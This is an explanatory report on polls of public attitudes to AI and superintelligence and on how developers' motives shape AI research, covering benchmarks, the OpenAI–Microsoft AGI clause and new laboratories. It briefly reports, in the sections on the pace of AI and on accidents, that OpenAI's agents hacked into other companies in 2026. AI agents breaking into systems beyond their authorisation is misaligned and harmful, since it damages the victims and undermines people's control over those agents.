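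Few people say they hope for companionship from AI, but using it that way is fairly common. About 5% of the Claude users who wanted personal growth or wellbeing wanted a romantic connection with AI, which is less than 1% of everyone interviewed. But one in ten Americans told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support. People may use chatbots this way without thinking that this is what AI should be for.

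Hopes also vary by region. Claude users in Africa and South Asia were more likely than others to want help starting a business, often because they had little access to funding. In South Asia, 13% put learning first, compared with 8% worldwide, and many cited a shortage of teachers. In sub-Saharan Africa, 24% of users had a negative view of AI, compared with 36% in Western Europe. But people who use Claude in Uganda or Nigeria are probably even less typical of their countries than those who use it in Germany.

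### Should anyone build superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI and campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the most detailed poll on this question, a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It published the results alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it will be safe.

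*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's full report on its poll, includes the descriptions of two kinds of AI that respondents read first. "Expert-level AI" could do a wide range of tasks as well as skilled human experts, without supervision, which is close to most definitions of AGI. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents also read that supporters of each kind expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks.

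The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Opposition to superhuman AI was stronger. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said "never", and 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could make it safe and control it. 16% supported building it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

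The institute got its headline figure of 64% by adding the people who said "never" to those who wanted proof of safety first. But someone who strongly wants superintelligence could also give the second answer. If we add the 34% to the 16% instead, half of Americans would accept superhuman AI on some terms. Both totals are correct, and the institute chose the one that suited its campaign.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, went further in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible. That 95% includes 11% who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business, which currently means a race, and 16% whom the pollster classed as ambiguous.

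However, one of the poll's scales may make people look less worried than they are. Respondents rated each risk from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason not to develop the technology. For superhuman AI, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason, but 23% called it a bad one. Some of that 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad, since it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans are unconcerned about it. People who knew least about AI may have misread the scale more often, which could help explain why 48% of them called extinction a good reason, compared with 79% of those who knew most.

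More neutral organisations mostly poll people about AI in general. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most respondents wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. This is consistent with the 30% who said "never", because people can oppose superhuman AI without wanting to give up the AI they have.

Comparable polls on AGI from outside the West are hard to find. The nearest is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military AI. It describes public opinion as "conditionally permissive". People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps some people want their own army to have AI because they think it is dangerous. If so, stronger fears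 about AGI wouldn't necessarily make people want to stop building it.

### How the wording changes the answer

In a 2023 poll of American voters, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Two years later, only 30% said "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll, which included waiting for proof of safety as an alternative. The second figure is probably lower because many people who agree with preventing superintelligence would accept it if someone showed that it was safe, though opinion may also have changed between the polls.

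Adding detail to a survey question can also change the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked two versions of a question about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. In both, 72% wanted to slow it down. The share who wanted to speed it up was 8% in the shorter version and 15% in the more detailed one, which left fewer people without a clear preference.

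Even offering a middle option makes a large difference to poll results. When Annenberg let people say that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, 35% did. Another 18% expected a positive effect and 39% a negative one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a poll in which 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful and 39% thought it would be more harmful. The negative share was the same in both polls, but the positive share was 24 points higher in the second. Some people who call the effects equal probably lean towards "helpful" if they have to choose. But Annenberg also surveyed all adults, not just voters, and asked specifically about the effect on the United States over ten years.

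### Do people want speed?

Hardly anyone thinks AI is developing too slowly. The table compares three polls from 2026. The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the second from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes the third poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

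| Poll | Month | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The AP-NORC poll ran from 24 to 28 September (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*), after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies. The incidents had no obvious effect on the share who said "too fast". Excluding those who were unsure, 75% of Pew's respondents had already said "too quickly" in February. But the pollsters asked different questions, so this comparison could easily hide a modest change in opinion. After the incidents, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

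People can think AI is moving too fast without making a slowdown their top priority. When Anthropic asked the public what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, only 27% put slowing its development among their top three choices. More people chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%).

These questions are also about the pace of AI, whereas the acceleration argument is about the pace of science. People are somewhat more favorable to AI when pollsters mention science. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. But 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Many people may therefore want faster cures without wanting everything else to speed up, while developers who promise a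 century of progress in a decade are offering faster change in everything.

### Competition with China

Public support for the rivalry motive depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. Most people in the CBS News poll said the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it was extremely or very important for the government to focus on competing with China, far fewer than said the same about protecting workers.

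People can hold all these views at once. They may want their country to stay ahead, but not if the consequences are bad enough. A politician who quotes only the CBS News result could give the impression that the public wants a race.

### Who wants AI to replace workers?

There is little public support for replacing human work in general. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Job loss was also the most common worry in Anthropic's survey of the public, at 64%. For most of the 14 workplace tasks in that survey, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own job. These results look less favourable than those from the survey of workers in the section on replacing human work, but those workers rated particular tasks after talking about how they did them.

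People are more positive when asked about eliminating dangerous jobs. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 65% thought this was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to. Many respondents must have agreed with both.

About a fifth of the Claude users mainly wanted more free time or financial independence. An entrepreneur in Honduras imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built up wealth. This resembles the old hope of escaping from work, except that the worker owns the machine, so it doesn't imply support for AI that lets an employer keep what it would have paid in wages.

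### Would something narrower be enough?

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey liked the benefits of expert-level AI much more than the idea of building it under current conditions. Curing diseases was the most popular benefit, and 83% called it a good reason to develop the technology. But 57% wanted developers to wait for proof that it was safe or never build it at all, so at least 40% must have given both answers.

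The more ambitious promises of superhuman AI were less popular. Only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build it, even though that includes curing diseases. Some people may have thought the goal was unrealistic, and others may not want to live for centuries. The result counts against Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early, which depends on people valuing very long lives.

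Much of what people hope for doesn't need AGI. When Anthropic asked Claude users whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes, and they were talking about ordinary chatbots. A nurse who wants less paperwork or a student who wants a patient tutor may need only a better version of what they have. But nobody knows whether a specialised program could cure Alzheimer's or whether that would take AGI.

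Quinnipiac also found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI proved more accurate. So even in medicine, where AI is most popular, they prefer that it assist people rather than replace them. But none of these pollsters seems to have asked people to choose between getting cures from AGI and getting them perhaps ten years later from safer, narrower AI. Some of the people who want AGI to wait might change their minds if they or their children were ill.

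### Does using AI show that people want AGI?

Developers can reply that what people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November. Most of these people use it by choice, and many pay for it. If people disliked AI as much as they say, we would expect them to use it less.

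This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI tools are useless, but it's much weaker evidence that people want AGI, because using a tool isn't consent to what it may become. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets has shown only that they want that help. The company may spend the money on a system that could take their job, and the customer can't buy the help without helping to fund that system. Cancelling a subscription wouldn't change the company's plans either.

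Using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge of it, according to Katherine Ognyanova, a researcher quoted in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which covers a July survey of 5,154 adults.

People may also use AI because others do. If half the translators in a city use it to work twice as fast, the rest may have to follow, even if every translator would have preferred that nobody had it. A freelance programmer in France told Anthropic that his balance of work and rest hadn't changed, but "you just have to run faster and faster to stay in place". People also use some AI without really choosing to. Six in ten Americans told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone wants them.

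Demand isn't rising on every measure. In Annenberg's survey, the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July. Most of the respondents were the same in both rounds. The summer holidays might explain the fall, and one dip doesn't show that people are giving up AI. But if rising use counts as evidence that the public wants AGI, a fall has to count as evidence against it.

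About 6% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They were much less likely than other people to want AI development slowed or stopped, and more likely to trust AI companies. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public.

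## How do these motives shape AI research?

People's reasons for building AGI affect which problems they work on, how they measure progress, which projects get money and which researchers stay. These reasons seem to have less effect on what kind of system gets built, because most developers have similar computers, data and methods.

### Automating AI research first

Someone who wants AGI to speed up everything else has good reason to automate AI research before medicine or law, because better AI could then speed up the rest. OpenAI is following a plan like this. The Information reports that Jakub Pachocki predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the company calls building this researcher its "North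 Star" for the next few years. The goal combines several strands of OpenAI's work, including reasoning models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has reached the intern stage by its own measurements, although people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. The goal already takes up a lot of resources. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the October figure at $2,400.

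OpenAI gives reasons besides speed for automating research. It says this would make advanced AI cheaper, and that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. It adds that these reasons don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement desirable. A company that mainly wanted safer AI could aim for an automated safety researcher, but OpenAI wants one that also advances deep learning. That goal fits the wish for speed better, unless the two kinds of research take the same skills and nobody could automate one without the other.

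AI researchers may also have started by automating their own work because they know it best, and a similar explanation applies to start-ups that automate programming. The researchers might have done this even if they had never heard of an intelligence explosion.

### What the tests reward

Someone who wants to replace workers needs to know which jobs a machine can do, and how much that would save. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines could do acceptably (quoted in Blili-Hamelin et al., *Unsocial Intelligence*).

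OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a similar practical test. It covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. The researchers priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median wage. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled work by the AI and a human expert.

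François Chollet's ARC puzzles grew out of a question about what intelligence is, and their answers have no commercial value. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles first appeared in 2019 alongside a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, rather than how well they do any particular task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help. The latest version replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments, which an AI has to explore to work out what its goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the puzzles as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and says they should help identify what AGI still requires.

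The choice of test can change what researchers work on. Better formatting, for example, is useful to an employer but doesn't help solve ARC puzzles. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to human experts mainly because of bad formatting, so they wrote a prompt that told it to turn its documents into images and check the layout. The share of agents that did this rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts also preferred the AI's work more often, by five percentage points.

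However, a test built from paid work doesn't prove that its makers want to replace workers. Patwardhan and colleagues say they want to measure AI's economic effects before they show up in statistics on growth and adoption, which a government worried about unemployment would also want to do. Their estimates of savings also assume that an expert reviews the AI's work and redoes it if necessary.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *JobBench* that tests like GDPval tell "a replacement story". Their own test uses duties that workers want to hand over, drawn from Shao and colleagues' survey of American workers. In GDPval, an AI edits a reporter's article using sources already gathered. In JobBench, it checks facts across several years of water-quality data, because checking reference material is what reporters most wanted to delegate. But a program that did this well could still put a fact-checker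 out of work, whatever reporters wanted. *JobBench* also took money into account, ranking occupations by total wages after excluding those whose workers didn't want automation.

### Contracts and money

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it could cover its costs by building a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead, though three years later it released ChatGPT. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI was predicting how the need for money would affect its research.

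The partnership also produced the "$100 billion definition of AGI" mentioned earlier. Willison quotes a report that the figure, from a 2023 agreement, was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as added to the usual requirement that AGI outperform people at most valuable work. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure depends on documents OpenAI gave to investors.

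The companies later weakened and then removed the clause that would have cut Microsoft off. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed such a claim. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

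It's hard to find a research decision that the $100 billion threshold influenced. In their 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that the economic definition helps guide OpenAI's engineering, but give no example. OpenAI also kept its 2028 target for an automated researcher after the clause was removed. Other terms had clearer effects. The 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to "independently pursue AGI", which added a possible competitor, but it also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to do so with OpenAI's intellectual property.

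Investors have also paid for research by laboratories that have nothing to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", independent AI laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* counts twelve laboratories that had raised more than $29 billion without selling anything, so the two counts must use different lists or dates.

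This money gives researchers time to follow their own aims, but their investors may still want a profit. Etzioni points out that OpenAI showed how valuable a research laboratory with the right product can become. An investor who puts $1 billion into each of ten laboratories triples their money if nine fail and the tenth returns $30 billion. Investors who think like this will prefer a laboratory that promises superintelligence to one that could reliably earn a modest profit from software for reading X-rays. The hope of profit can push research towards AGI even when AGI is a long way from earning anything.

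### Who joins and who leaves

Researchers often leave a laboratory because they disagree with its aims or methods. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes several newer companies whose founders also came from OpenAI, including Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Low (2026) reports that many leading researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude will never match human intelligence, though the companies that make them disagree. Low also says neolabs, or new AI labs, are drawing promising students away from universities. Radical Blog presents neolabs as a chance for researchers to shape the basic direction of AI, but the investment firm that owns the blog has money in AI companies and so has a reason to make this sound attractive.

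A laboratory's outlook can change as people leave, even if nobody there changes their mind. Suppose half of a laboratory's staff have serious doubts about building AGI, and 20% of the doubters leave each year compared with 5% of the others. If new recruits have doubts in the same proportion as the staff who remain, doubters will make up only 37% of the laboratory after three years. When someone like Jacob Coxon resigns in protest, the public hears a warning, but the company also loses one of the people most likely to object internally.

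We don't know how large this effect is, because people rarely leave for just one reason. A researcher who moves to a neolab may want a different purpose, a different method, more authority or a bigger share of the company.

### Six traps

The position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argues that AGI is a bad goal for the field whatever the motives of those who pursue it. It describes six "traps" that the goal makes worse:

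- **Illusion of consensus.** People talk about AGI as if they all wanted the same thing. OpenAI's Charter defines it by the work it can do, for example, while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly also required huge profits.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague ideas make claims hard to test. One group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that could mean almost anything.
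- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a choice about what is worth having as purely technical, as Legg and Hutter did when they reduced intelligence to a formula.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. For decades most of them neglected deep learning, while industry bet heavily on expert systems, which follow rules taken from human specialists.
- **Generality debt.** Developers promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for. Tests of "holistic" ability often turn out to be collections of unrelated tasks that don't match what users need.
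- **Normalized exclusion.** The people affected have no say in what researchers build. Image-recognition software from large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and this was still happening more than eight years after someone first pointed it out.

Several of these examples have little to do with AGI. The software that mislabelled people was narrow, and researchers were neglecting deep learning long before today's AGI companies existed. AGI plausibly makes the illusion of consensus and generality debt worse, since the term is vague and implies generality. Showing that it also leads to worse science would require comparing groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't attempt.

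They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals. "Find more tumours than a radiologist does in scans from ordinary hospitals" is specific enough, because we could tell whether a program had succeeded. They also want computing power spread more evenly over different goals and approaches, and more influence for users and experts from other fields. This wouldn't necessarily rule out AGI as one goal among many. After all, they regret the decades of neglect faced by researchers whose unpopular idea turned out to work.

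Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal sounds no more specific than AGI, and OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of, for instance, patients, and that people could democratically settle disagreements about what counts as a benefit.

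### In defence of a single goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the view that AGI would be a good goal if people defined it better. One example is the work of Morris and others, who in 2023 separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and suggested levels of AGI modelled on those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such efforts might work, but they think the word now attracts so much hype that careful definitions won't help much. They also think people like AGI as a goal because it offers one vision for the whole field, and they want to avoid having a single vision.

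A supporter of AGI could reply that the field needs a shared goal. If one group works on computer vision, another on language and a third on planning, none of them has much reason to make its system work with the others'. A goal that requires all three would give them a reason, and OpenAI seems to be using its automated researcher as such a goal. But a goal doesn't have to be as vague as AGI to bring people together. Thousands of engineers worked on landing people on the Moon, which had a clear test of success.

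The history of AI offers a better argument against dividing the field among many specific goals. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" observes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but kept losing to people who used general methods, mainly search and learning, with far more computing power. A divided field might therefore waste years on specialised techniques that a general one will soon overtake.

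Sutton's lesson is a good reason to use general methods, but someone who accepts it doesn't need a general goal and could apply those methods to one specific problem after another. For example, a program that learns Go by playing millions of games against itself uses a method that works for other things too, but the program can only play Go.

### Would other motives have produced other machines?

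Hardware probably did more than anyone's motives to make deep learning successful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s because of a "hardware lottery", in which chips that do many calculations at once became widely available and happened to suit it. People would have noticed that it worked whether they wanted to understand the mind or replace clerks.

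Companies with different stated aims have also ended up with similar products. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, but it and OpenAI both sell chatbots and coding agents. On JobBench's main set of tasks in May 2026, Anthropic's best system scored 45.9% and OpenAI's 42.7%, while no other company's system scored above 19%. This could mean that motives don't matter much. It could also mean that the two companies' real motives are more alike than their public statements, since they share a history as well as a technology.

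The tests that developers use don't closely match any one motive. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 tests of AI agents with 1,016 American occupations. The tests concentrate on programming, though most labour and economic value are in other kinds of work. If developers were only after the money spent on wages, we would expect them to spread their efforts across more occupations. The wish to automate AI research could explain the emphasis on programming, but so could the large supply of code to learn from and the ease of checking it.

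Accidents also shape AI research. After its agents hacked into other companies in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, although its mission had not changed. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after the incident.

Even restrictions may only redirect research. In August OpenAI tightened security around its newest model, Astra, and the number of chips used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for other experiments. Once a company has bought that many chips, someone will find a use for them, whatever the company's original motive.

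Two neolabs provide some evidence that purpose does affect what people build. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both held senior technical posts at OpenAI, and both raised billions of dollars for new companies. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, says safe superintelligence is its only product. Murati's company says it wants AI to extend human will and judgement, and it has released Tinker, a platform that lets people customise AI models for themselves. This difference is what we would expect if purpose mattered, but two companies are too few to show much.

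AlphaFold, the protein-prediction program, is a useful test case because DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" but built something narrow, which can't hold a conversation or play chess. Protein prediction was well suited to machine learning. Biologists had spent about fifty years collecting protein structures in a public database, and since 1994 they had run a regular competition to predict unpublished structures. DeepMind's researchers designed parts of the network specifically for proteins. A biologist with no interest in AGI would probably have wanted much the same program, and in 2021 David Baker's university group published a similar one, RoseTTAFold, after DeepMind had outlined its approach.

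The wish for AGI may still have made AlphaFold possible. It helped DeepMind attract money and researchers, who solved protein structure prediction before specialists who had worked on it for decades. A company that cared only about revenue might not have paid for years of work on proteins and then given away the predicted structures. But AlphaFold didn't require AGI, and it also fits what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, since its makers had a specific goal and a clear way to tell whether they had reached it.
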